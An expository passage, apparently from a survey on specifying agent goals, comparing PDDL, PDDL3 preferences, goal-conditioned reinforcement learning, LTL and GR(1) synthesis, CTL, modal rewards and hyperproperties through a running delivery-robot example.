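To remove arbitrary formulas, the translator adds actions that evaluate each part of a formula, starting with the smallest parts. If the preconditions have m parts in total, each original step becomes at most m + 1 steps. Using conditional effects can't reduce this increase to a constant factor. The proof relies on a theorem about the same odd-number problem, which Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser published in 1984. It states that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can't compute whether an odd number of inputs is on. A fixed number of planning steps with conditional effects amounts to such a circuit.

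If the state description is incomplete, the agent may take an action only if its precondition is true in every state that matches the description. When the description leaves everything open, checking one precondition means checking that a formula is true in all 2ⁿ states. This is why a translation is impossible in the last row of the table, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy, a standard series of complexity classes, does not collapse. Most complexity theorists believe that it does not.

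Nebel allows only conjunctions as goals, to keep the comparison with weaker languages fair. But a designer can turn any goal formula into a precondition by adding an action "finish" that requires the formula and makes a new fact "done" true. The goal is then "done", and no other action is possible after "finish". Formulas in goals therefore cause the same difficulties as formulas in preconditions.

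In practice, polynomially longer plans can be too long. Nebel notes that planners of the time could only handle plans of far fewer than 100 steps. He suggests using the results as a guide to how much work it takes to extend a planner. A feature that can be translated away with little growth is easy to add, while other features probably require changes to the planning algorithm.

### Constraints on the whole plan

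A formula about the final state can't require a robot to avoid the stairwell on the way, unless the state records where the robot has been. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition so that goals could constrain the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. A condition without a temporal operator still applies to the final state, so goals written for earlier versions of PDDL keep their meaning.

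The operators come from LTL. They include "always", "sometime", "at most once", "within" a deadline, and "sometime before" another condition. R1 becomes

`(always (not (at robot stairwell)))`

and "sometime before" can express that a badge check must precede a handover. Combined with quantifiers, the operators distinguish goals that sound alike in English. "All blocks are on the table at some point" could mean that one state has all of them on the table, or that each block is there at some time, perhaps after another has left. In PDDL3, "sometime" comes before "for all" in one formula and after it in the other.

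Gerevini and Long don't allow nested temporal operators in PDDL3, so that competitors can support the language more easily. They give "every time a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded" as a goal that would need an additional operator. PDDL3 can't express R3 either, because its plans are finite and R3 has no last visit.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. The designer gives each preference a weight and adds the penalties to quantities such as time or fuel. Here too the position of the quantifier matters. If "every parcel is downstairs" is one preference, the penalty is the same for leaving one parcel upstairs as for leaving 200. If each parcel has its own preference, the penalty for leaving 200 is 200 times as large.

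In an example from the paper, someone has three jobs to finish, and would also like to take a coffee break, take it when everyone else does, and review a paper. The cost to minimise is

$$5 \times \text{hours} + 4 \times \text{no shared break} + 2 \times \text{no break} + 1 \times \text{no review}.$$

| Plan | Hours | Shared break | Any break | Review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | No | No | No | 27 |
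| 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes | 34 |

Plan 1 scores best. With these weights, satisfying all three preferences is worth 7 points, or 84 minutes, so a plan that needs more than 84 extra minutes to satisfy them cannot score best. The person choosing the weights may not have intended this.

Giving one preference strict priority over time is harder still. Its weight has to exceed the largest possible cost of time, which the designer may not know. Gerevini and Long suggest minimising

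$$\text{violated}(C) + 1 - \frac{1}{\text{total time}},$$

where violated(C) is 1 if the plan violates preference C and 0 otherwise. The time terms always add up to less than 1, so time only breaks ties. This works only if every plan takes at least one unit of time. For a plan that takes a tenth of a unit, the time terms add up to −9, which outweighs the penalty for violating C.

### Target states in reinforcement learning

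Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy that receives a goal along with the current state. The goal is often a target state. *DAGR* (2026) describes the field as training agents to reach any specified goal state. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) represents goals as desired states or observations, and excludes abstract goals and temporal-logic formulas unless they can be mapped to observable states, waypoints or properties that a rule can check.

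Such a goal is a list with one entry, so it has the same fault as the complete target state in the parcel example. A photograph of three parcels on the ground floor also shows where the robot is and how bright the room is. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) proposes that a good internal representation of the goal should keep what the agent needs to reach it and discard everything else. This can remove details that the agent can't control, such as the lighting. The agent still can't tell whether the robot's position is part of the goal, because the robot can control its position and the photograph looks the same whether or not it matters.

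In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out that many states can satisfy an everyday goal such as folding the laundry, and that one state can satisfy several goals. They use Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode. An agent never sees the same observation twice, so a target state from an earlier world is useless as a goal. They instead define 512 conditions that a program can check, such as having a certain amount of wood or standing next to a tree. These conditions carry over to new worlds for the same reason the formula for R2 carries over to new buildings.

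Conditions also complicate a common training method, hindsight relabelling. If an agent aims for room A but ends up in room B, the method treats the run as a successful attempt to reach B. This assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal. Matthews and colleagues drop this assumption and train a network that estimates the value of every action for all 512 goals at once. Training this network is 34% slower than learning one goal at a time, but relabelling every step with each goal separately would be 264 times slower than their method. The network did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than ordinary methods on easy ones. Combining it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network fixed this.

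The 512 conditions are still a fixed list. A user can ask the agent for wood or for a place next to a tree, but can't ask for both together unless that combination is on the list. Listing every combination would take 2⁵¹² entries. The method lets users describe states, but it lacks the connectives that make a logical language compact.

Images remain useful when a target is hard to describe in words. According to *Attacca* (2026), which trains agents in the game Minecraft, text can name any target but can't show what an unfamiliar one looks like. A video of someone performing the task mixes the target with that person's behaviour and surroundings. Earlier systems marked the target in an image of the agent's current view, which works only once the target is visible. *Attacca* instead uses a marked image from a different world and trains the agent to find a matching object in its own. The image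 therefore stands for any state in which the agent has found an object of that kind, rather than for one target state.

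## A patrolling robot: goals in linear temporal logic

A patrol has no final state, so a goal that only describes final states cannot specify it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a patrolling robot that moves between 12 regions and searches regions 1, 3, 5 and 8 for Nemo. If it finds him, it has to stay where it is and turn on its camera. If he disappears, it has to turn the camera off and resume the search. The researchers write this task as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program turns the formula into a controller.

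### The operators

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run. Formulas have the grammar

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi,$$

where p is an atomic proposition. "Not" and "or" have their usual meanings. The two temporal operators are "next" (X) and "until" (U):

- X φ is true at moment i if φ is true at moment i + 1.
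- φ U ψ is true at moment i if ψ is true at some moment k ≥ i and φ is true at every moment from i up to, but not including, k.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. The formula F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present moment.

Suppose the delivery robot starts in the lobby and then repeats moments 1 to 4 forever:

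| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Lobby | Room A | Room A | Charger | Room B | Room A | … |
| Battery warning | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | … |

| Formula | Meaning | On this run |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot starts in room A | False |
| X A | It is in room A at the next moment | True |
| F charger | It reaches the charger eventually | True (moment 3) |
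| G ¬stairwell | It never enters the stairwell (R1) | True |
| ¬charger U low | It stays away from the charger until a warning | True (warning at moment 2) |
| ¬low U B | It reaches room B before any warning | False |
| GF A | It is in room A infinitely often | True |
| FG A | From some moment on, it never leaves room A | False |

"Until" requires its second condition to come true. The formula "¬handover U badge" therefore requires a badge check at some point, while the rule "never hand over a parcel before checking a badge" allows a robot to do neither. The weak until operator, W, expresses this rule as "¬handover W badge", where φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

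R3 (keep visiting rooms A and B, and recharge after every low-battery warning) becomes

$$\mathsf{GF}\,A \;\land\; \mathsf{GF}\,B \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{low} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}).$$

The run above satisfies the formula. The first two parts must stay separate, because GF (A ∧ B) would require the robot to be in both rooms at once. The third part sets no deadline for charging, and one charge can satisfy it for several warnings.

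### Splitting a goal into safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) shows how to split any property of runs into a safety part and a liveness part. For a property P, the safety part S contains every run for which each finite beginning is also the beginning of some run in P. The liveness part L contains all runs in P and all runs outside S. A run is in both S and L exactly when it is in P.

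L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S, and therefore in L.

The split matters because the two parts need different kinds of proof. An invariant is enough to prove a safety property, but proving a liveness property requires something like a distance to the goal that cannot keep shrinking forever.

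If any state can follow any other, no past behaviour violates R3, so S contains every run and R3 is pure liveness. In a real building, the robot may run out of power in a corridor, and then no continuation satisfies R3. If that is the only way the robot can get trapped, R3 combines the safety property "never get stranded" with the liveness property "either get stranded or keep visiting both rooms and recharging after warnings".

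Other requirements have a safety part even without a map. Suppose the manager wants the robot to recharge after each warning and not to enter room B before it has done so:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{low} \rightarrow (\neg B \;\mathsf{U}\; \mathit{charger})).$$

The safety part replaces U with W, and the liveness part is G (low → F charger).

The split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also proved that if there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For R1, these could be "avoid the stairwell or end up in room A forever" and "avoid the stairwell or end up in room B forever". No finite beginning of a run rules out either property, but a run can satisfy both only by avoiding the stairwell.

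### From a formula to a controller

In the 1950s, Alonzo Church envisioned synthesis, which means computing a policy that works whatever the environment does, according to Randour's *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The goal GF A ∧ GF B illustrates the usual method, in a building where a corridor connects the two rooms.

The first step turns the formula into an automaton with three modes: "A next", "B next" and "round complete". The automaton switches from "A next" to "B next" when the robot is in room A, and from "B next" to "round complete" when the robot is in room B. One moment later, it starts a new round. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "round complete" infinitely often. A finite automaton that accepts infinite runs this way is called a Büchi automaton.

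The second step combines the automaton with the map. Three places and three modes give at most nine combinations. The mode supplies the memory that a stationary policy lacks. In the corridor, for example, the robot should head for room A in one mode and for room B in another.

The third step treats the problem as a game. Suppose room B has a door that people open and close. In each turn, the environment sets the door open or closed, then the robot sees it and moves. The robot wins if it completes infinitely many rounds of visits, whatever happens to the door.

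An algorithm can find the states from which the robot wins much as it finds the largest maintainable set for an invariant. It starts with all "round complete" states as targets, deletes every target from which the robot cannot force another visit to a target, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The robot wins from every state where it can force a visit to a remaining target, and its strategy is to keep moving closer to one.

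In this game every target drops out, because the environment can keep the door shut forever. No controller can satisfy the formula, so the specification is unrealisable. Adding an assumption changes this:

$$\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{open} \rightarrow (\mathsf{GF}\,A \land \mathsf{GF}\,B).$$

The robot can now wait at the door and go through when it opens.

### What synthesis costs

The doubly exponential complexity of LTL synthesis arises in two stages. Bauer and Haslum note in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that a Büchi automaton for an LTL formula can need exponentially many states. The automaton may also be nondeterministic, in which case the right choice of transition can depend on how the run continues. A controller cannot know in advance what the environment will do, so synthesis usually needs a deterministic automaton, and making the automaton deterministic can cause another exponential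 increase in the number of states.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoid this by using a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A specification in this fragment has the form "assumptions about the environment imply requirements on the robot". Each side contains a condition on the initial state, rules for what may change from one moment to the next, and goals of the form GF b, where b has no temporal operators. The formula therefore directly describes the starting positions, permitted moves and winning condition of a game.

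The formula also encodes the map. For example, G (r₁ → X (r₁ ∨ r₉)) means that from region 1 the robot can only stay or move to region 9. For the Nemo task, the assumptions are that the robot does not see Nemo at first and that its sensor reading can change only in the four search regions. The goals are GF (r₁ ∨ nemo) and the same formula with r₃, r₅ and r₈ in place of r₁. Seeing Nemo satisfies all four goals, so the robot may stay with him as long as he is there.

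Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the synthesis time as O(n³), where n is the number of states in the game. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives a quadratic bound. Both bounds are polynomial in n, but n can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. The Nemo task has 14 propositions, so there are 16,384 combinations of truth values. Its rules allow at most 16 of them, one for each region without Nemo and one for each search region with him.

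An earlier paper, *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007), describes a nursery robot that listens for crying babies in two regions and, when it hears one, looks for an adult in three others. Synthesis took 2 seconds and produced a controller with 41 states. By 2009, the researchers could generate a controller with 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer.

The restricted form cannot express some goals, such as FG A, "at some point, settle in room A for good", if nothing marks when that point has come. The third part of R3 does not have the required form either, but a designer can translate it by adding a proposition "owed" that becomes true at a warning and false at the charger. The goal is then GF ¬owed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that they could express or translate most specifications they encountered.

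### When no controller exists

Kress-Gazit and colleagues distinguish three reasons a task can be unrealisable. The task may contradict itself, like "go to region 1 and never leave region 4". The map may make it impossible, if the robot has to travel between unconnected regions. Or the environment may be able to prevent it, like the people who keep the door shut.

Contradictions can be hard to spot in a long list of rules. In the largest example, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. It must not herd a dog and a cat at the same time. It must start herding a dog when it sees one, unless it is already herding a cat. In the first version of the rules, it also had to start herding a cat when it saw one, unless it was already herding a mouse. If a dog and a cat appear together, the robot cannot obey all three rules, so the program produced no controller. The researchers then added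 an exception to the cat rule for when the robot also senses a dog.

If the robot has no winning strategy, the environment has one, and the standard term for it is a counterstrategy (*INPROVF*, 2025). In the door example, the counterstrategy is to keep the door shut. From this, the designer can see which assumption is missing.

An algorithm can also look for missing assumptions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start by assuming that the environment is fair, meaning that if it has infinitely many chances to make a move, it makes that move infinitely often. If the robot can win under these assumptions, the algorithm goes through them one at a time and drops each one the robot can still win without. None of the remaining assumptions can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard.

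Even if the designer cannot justify any such assumption, the robot can still follow a cooperative strategy, which *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) defines as one that achieves the goal for at least one behaviour of the environment. Waiting at the door is better than giving up, because people rarely keep a door shut just to block a robot.

### Winning by making the environment fail

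An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a robot can satisfy "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the robot succeeds" by preventing the environment from behaving as assumed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets hurt, and then injures one of the team's own players.

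Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. Majumdar and colleagues describe a maze with two rows of three cells, where the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. The robots are meant to take turns in the middle, but a synthesis tool called slugs found a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then parks in the lower left corner forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied.

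One remedy is to interpret the implication more strictly. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before the system grants it. The guarantee is that the system grants each request at the next moment. Under the ordinary implication, the system can win by refusing the first request, which stops the environment from making any more. GR(1) synthesis prevents this by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, it can again win by never granting anything, because no finite delay violates that guarantee.

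Another remedy is to restrict the assumptions. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) argues that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment has a strategy that fulfils it whatever the agent does. The assumption about the second robot fails this test because the first robot can block the second. The test detects the problem, but it also rejects a reasonable description of two robots sharing a corridor.

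Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require the robot's strategy to always leave the environment some way to meet its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm has the same quadratic bound as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, and in the maze it finds the strategy in which the robots take turns. No LTL formula can express the added requirement, because it concerns what could still happen at each moment. The next section covers requirements of this kind.

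None of this helps if the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system built for fewer than 100 planes. When 100 or more arrive, the specification no longer requires the system to serve any of them. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) deals with partial violations by computing a separate strategy for each set of assumptions that might hold. The controller monitors the environment and switches between these strategies as it runs.

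A designer can also weaken the broken assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter that controls two devices' access to a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while it is locked. The original specification assumes that the arbiter is never locked. When a lock occurred, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues show that replacing G unlocked with GF unlocked, which allows temporary locks but not permanent ones, keeps all the original guarantees achievable.

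### Where LTL stops

Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that LTL cannot express "p holds at every second moment, with anything in between". An automaton with two alternating states can check this by requiring p in one state and accepting anything in the other. The obvious formula, p ∧ G (p → XX p), is too strict because if p is also true at moment 1, it must then be true at moments 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Wolper's proof uses runs in which p is false at exactly one moment k. Such a run meets the requirement if k is odd and violates it if k is even. But a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with k greater than n, whether k is odd or even, so it cannot express the requirement.

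Properties that a Büchi automaton can recognise are called omega-regular. Every LTL formula expresses an omega-regular property, but some omega-regular properties, such as "p holds at every even step", cannot be expressed in LTL using p alone. If the state also contains a proposition "even" that is true at even steps and false at odd ones, the formula G (even → p) expresses this property.

Automata also can't express every goal, because they have finitely many states. For example, no automaton can express "collect some parcels, hand over exactly as many, then rest at the charger forever". If an automaton with k states accepts every correct run, then two of the runs with 0, 1, …, k parcels must leave it in the same state when the robot finishes collecting. It therefore also accepts an incorrect run, in which the robot collects the number of parcels from one of these runs and hands over the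 number from the other. For a similar reason, automata can't express R7's limit of 5% late deliveries, which depends on comparing two counts that can grow without limit.

### When runs end

Plans are finite, so planning with LTL goals requires deciding how to evaluate formulas at the end of a plan. In LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, a formula's truth depends only on the states up to and including the last one. X φ is false at the last state because no state follows it.

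This changes the meaning of familiar formulas. GF A requires the robot to be in room A at or after every moment, including the last one, so it now means only that the run ends in room A. FG A means the same. The first two parts of R3 would require the robot to end in both rooms, which is impossible. For a robot with a fixed shift, the manager could ask for at least one visit to each room, F A ∧ F B, but this is a different goal.

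Bauer and Haslum study an alternative common in planning, which treats the last state as if it repeated forever. This fits the usual planning assumption that only the agent's actions change the world. The two approaches agree on every formula without "next" but can differ on the others. For example, if a run consists of a single state in which p is true, X p is false in LTLf but true if that state repeats.

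Repeating the last state doesn't make R3 satisfiable, because the robot would stay in one place forever. It does preserve all the equivalences of ordinary LTL, so a planner can simplify formulas in the usual ways. It also adds new ones, such as the equivalence of GF (p ∧ q) and GF p ∧ GF q. In ordinary LTL these formulas differ, because p and q could take turns forever without ever holding together.

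A third option, from software monitoring, is to allow the answer "inconclusive". A formula is true only if every continuation of the run satisfies it, and false only if none does. If the robot finishes a shift without entering the stairwell, R1 is inconclusive, because the robot could still enter it tomorrow. R3 is inconclusive after every finite run, as long as any state can follow any other.

Finite runs also simplify the automata. A planner has to check after each action whether the goal formula is true yet. One method rewrites the formula at every step to describe what remains to be done, but the formula can grow exponentially. Bauer and Haslum instead construct an ordinary finite automaton, which can be made deterministic with standard algorithms. The resulting automaton may be large, but checking each new state then takes constant time.

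### Goal types in agent programming

Agent programming languages usually support achievement and maintenance goals, but not arbitrary LTL formulas. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) adds several goal types that go beyond these two without allowing every LTL formula. Each type has its own LTL pattern, in which the conditions φ, τ and τ′ contain no temporal operators.

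| Goal type | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Achieve φ | F φ |
| Always maintain φ | G φ |
| Maintain φ until τ | φ U τ |
| Reach τ, then maintain φ forever | F (τ ∧ G φ) |
| Reach τ, then maintain φ until τ′ | F (τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) |
| After every τ, maintain φ until τ′ | G (τ → (φ U τ′)) |

One of their examples is an assistant that schedules a meeting. An achievement goal would end once the meeting is in everyone's calendar, even if someone cancels the next day. The better goal is to schedule the meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place:

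$$\mathsf{F}(\mathit{scheduled} \land (\mathit{available} \;\mathsf{U}\; \mathit{meeting})).$$

The agent can handle this formula in two steps instead of planning for it as a whole. It first adopts the goal of achieving "scheduled and available". Once it believes both are true, it replaces this goal with one of maintaining availability until the meeting. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk explain in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework* that this approach makes the new goal types usable on existing agent platforms, which lack planners for LTL.

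The patterns are sometimes stricter than the English sentences they translate. Dastani and colleagues translate "don't book travel until the budget is approved" as ¬book U approved. This formula is false if approval never comes, even if the agent never books anything, and they note that approval may be entirely outside the agent's control. Weak until would avoid this problem because it doesn't require that approval ever come.

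Even R3 fits the patterns as a formula, since the last pattern becomes GF τ′ when τ and φ are both "true". But the agent would then adopt the goal of maintaining "true" until it is in room A, which gives it no plan for going there. Dastani and colleagues assume that the underlying maintenance goals work correctly, and here only that assumption would ensure that the robot reaches room A.

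## Being able to return: goals about possible futures and sets of runs

R4 requires that the delivery robot always be able to get back to the charger. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss a nearly identical instruction, that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. A robot can obey either instruction without ever going back, and one that does go back may have broken it on the way, for instance by entering a room that it got out of only by luck. The record of a single run omits the places where the robot could have gone but didn't.

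### Branching time

Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes all the runs that can start from a state. These runs form a tree, because they branch wherever more than one thing can happen next. In CTL, every temporal operator comes with a path quantifier in front of it, either A ("on all runs from here") or E ("on at least one run from here"). R4 becomes

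$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{charger},$$

which means that at every moment of every run, some continuation reaches the charger.

Suppose a robot in the lobby can either stay there or go to the charger, and always returns to the lobby from the charger.

| Formula | Meaning | In the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| EF charger | The robot can reach the charger | True |
| AF charger | It reaches the charger whatever happens | False (it may stay in the lobby) |
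| EG lobby | It can stay in the lobby forever | True |
| AG EF charger | It can always get back to the charger (R4) | True |
| AG AF charger | It visits the charger infinitely often | False |

A program can check R4 with two searches. The first works backwards from the charger and marks every state from which the robot can reach it. The second works forwards from the starting state and looks for a state without a mark. R4 is true if this search finds none.

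### Why LTL cannot express R4

An LTL formula is true of a graph if it is true of every run in the graph. If we delete the connection from the lobby to the charger, the only remaining run from the lobby is the one in which the robot stays there forever. That run was also possible in the original graph, so any LTL formula that is true of the original graph is also true of the smaller one. But R4 is true of the original graph and false of the smaller one, so no LTL formula can express R4.

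The proof relies only on LTL formulas being evaluated on each run separately, so it also shows that R4 can't be expressed by automata or any other language evaluated this way. It assumes that the propositions stay the same. If a designer adds the label "can return" to every state from which the robot can reach the charger, R4 becomes the invariant G (can return), but someone has to work out the labels again for each building.

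### What CTL cannot express

CTL can express R3 as AG AF A ∧ AG AF B ∧ AG (low → AF charger). But it can't express the LTL formula FG p, which means that p is always true from some moment on.

Suppose a robot may wait in the lobby for any length of time, even forever. If it leaves, it passes through the corridor once and then stays in the depot forever. Every run satisfies FG ¬corridor. The closest CTL formula, AF AG ¬corridor, is false, because a robot that waits in the lobby forever could still enter the corridor at any moment. The formula AF EG ¬corridor is too weak, because it is true of any robot that can wait in the lobby forever, even one that can also go back and forth between the lobby and the corridor forever. The full proof that no CTL formula works uses pairs of ever larger graphs. In each pair, only one graph satisfies FG p, but every CTL formula up to a given length has the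 same truth value on both.

CTL also can't express the patrol with an assumption about the door, GF open → (GF A ∧ GF B). CTL\* contains both CTL and LTL because it allows path quantifiers and temporal operators to be combined freely. A single CTL\* formula can require both this patrol and R4.

### Which futures count

In *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, Zhao (2010) gives the example of a driver who must stay within four miles of a petrol station throughout a trip. The road to the station need not be on the driver's route, so the goal concerns both the route the driver takes and other routes the driver could take.

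The slippery ramp in the corner of the building shows why the difference matters. Suppose the charger is in the corridor, between the lobby and the ramp. If the formula covers everything the robot could do, AG EF charger is false, because the robot could drive onto the ramp and be unable to return. Yet a robot that never uses the ramp does what the manager wants. If the formula covers only the runs that the robot's policy allows, a robot that stays in the lobby violates R4, because it never goes to the charger, even though it could.

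Zhao's logic π-CTL\* solves this with separate quantifiers for the runs of the agent's policy. R4 becomes A<sub>pol</sub> G EF charger, where A<sub>pol</sub> covers only the policy's runs and E covers all possible runs. A planner can find all states from which the robot can reach the charger, then use the deletion procedure for invariants to find the states from which the robot can stay within that set. In the example, those states are the lobby and the corridor.

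"Able" is still ambiguous. If other people open and close the door of a side room, a robot in that room might reach the charger, so EF charger is true, but the robot has no policy that guarantees this. Zhao's second logic, P-CTL\*, can express the stronger requirement that such a policy exists, because it can quantify over policies. It can also express the goal of trying one's best, for example guaranteeing a delivery if some policy can do so, and otherwise choosing a policy under which the delivery is possible. Zhao notes that program specifications have no goals of this kind.

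### Rewards that depend on what is possible

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if its evaluation depends on what the agent could have done. A modal reward function R<sup>◇</sup>(s, a, τ) depends on the state s, the action a and the environment's transition function τ. For example, it could give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't return to the start.

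In any single environment, an ordinary Markov reward can produce the same policy ordering as the modal reward. The designer substitutes that environment's τ into the modal reward, which leaves a function of only s and a. Skalse and Abate also prove that no single ordinary reward function does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous. They call a modal reward vacuous if one ordinary reward function does produce the same ordering in every environment, so this half of their theorem follows directly from the definition. The theorem doesn't identify which tasks are vacuous.

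No ordinary reward function can express R4, as an example with two buildings shows. In each building, the robot starts in a hall with the charger and can enter room X or room Y and stay there. Only room X has a way back to the hall in the first building, and only room Y does in the second. The modal reward is −1 for each step that begins with the robot in a room with no way back, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first building, staying in X scores 0 and staying in Y scores −9. In the second, the scores are reversed. But a robot that enters X and stays there goes through the same states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward function gives it the same return in both, and likewise for Y. It therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings, and that ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

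Under the inclusion definition of expressiveness, which allows a new specification for each environment, modal rewards express nothing that Markov rewards can't. Skalse and Abate reply that a designer using Markov rewards would have to list all the states from which the agent can return, while reinforcement learning is meant to work in unknown environments. This is a good reason to want modal rewards for a learning agent, but it matters little for a planner with a map, which can compute the list with one backward search.

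Modal tasks may also make an agent more robust. An agent that has learned to avoid states close to danger, and not only the danger itself, has a margin for error in the real world if its simulator underestimates some risks.

### A sketch of a learning method

Skalse and Abate outline how an agent could learn modal tasks, but they don't test the method. The agent learns one or more side tasks along with its main task. For R4, the side task has a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the charger and a discount factor close to 1. Its optimal value V\*(s) is the expected return if the robot did nothing but pursue the side task from state s, and is 0 if there is no way back. The reward for the main task is then

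$$R(s,a,s') \cdot \tanh V^*(s'),$$

where R is the ordinary reward and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as V\* grows. The agent estimates V\* with Q-learning, which can learn the value of going to the charger while the agent is doing something else. As this estimate improves, so does the reward for the main task.

The formula reduces the reward too little when the robot is unlikely to get back, and it fails when R is negative. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the charger is ten steps away, and the robot can stay there once it arrives. If the robot is certain to get back, V\* is about 91 and the robot receives nearly its full reward. If it has only a 1% chance of getting back and a failure is permanent, V\* is about 0.91, but the robot still receives 72% of its reward. If R is −1 for every step, the robot receives 0 once it is trapped, so it has a reason to get trapped.

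Skalse and Abate also suggest letting the reward depend on formulas of a probabilistic version of CTL. These formulas can set a threshold, for example by requiring a way back that works with at least 95% probability, which would avoid the first problem.

### Comparing several runs

Suppose the robot sometimes carries confidential parcels, and people in the corridors should not be able to tell when it does. A run in which it carries one through the north corridor is acceptable if it would have taken an ordinary parcel the same way. So whether one run is acceptable depends on other runs.

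Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a general term for such requirements. A property of runs is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's runs is one of those sets. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. R7's limit of 5% late deliveries is also a hyperproperty if the manager means 5% over all runs rather than within each run. So is R6, if each trip counts as a separate run, because no single trip can show that the robot switched corridors.

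Removing runs from a system can't make it violate a property of single runs, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Deleting the connection to the charger likewise removed runs and caused a violation of R4. If runs record the robot's states, R4 is also a hyperproperty, because it requires every beginning of a run to also be the beginning of a run that later reaches the charger.

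Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over runs to LTL and marks each proposition with the run that it refers to. With *l* for the public input at the start and *o* for the visible output, "secret inputs do not affect visible outputs" becomes

$$\forall \pi.\,\forall \pi'.\;(l_\pi \leftrightarrow l_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,(o_\pi \leftrightarrow o_{\pi'}).$$

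If two runs have the same public input, their visible outputs must agree at every moment. The formula doesn't need to include the secret inputs, because it covers all pairs of runs, including pairs with different secrets.

This version also forbids the robot from choosing its corridor by coin toss, although that would reveal nothing. A weaker version allows coin tosses and requires that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public inputs and visible outputs of the second. Its formula has the form ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″.

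CTL\* can't make these comparisons, because its formulas can refer to only one run at a time. HyperLTL can't express R4, because its quantifiers all come at the beginning of the formula, while R4 requires a new choice of run at every moment. Clarkson and colleagues also define HyperCTL\*, which allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula and can express both these comparisons and R4.

### What checking costs

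The time needed to check whether a finite graph satisfies a formula depends on the logic. For HyperLTL, it depends mainly on how many times the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists" (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*).

| Logic | Time in the size of the graph | Time in the length of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Linear | Linear |
| LTL and CTL\* | Linear | Exponential |
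| HyperLTL, no switch | Polynomial | At least exponential |
| HyperLTL, one switch | Exponential (PSPACE-complete) | At least exponential |
| HyperLTL, each further switch | One more exponential | One more exponential |

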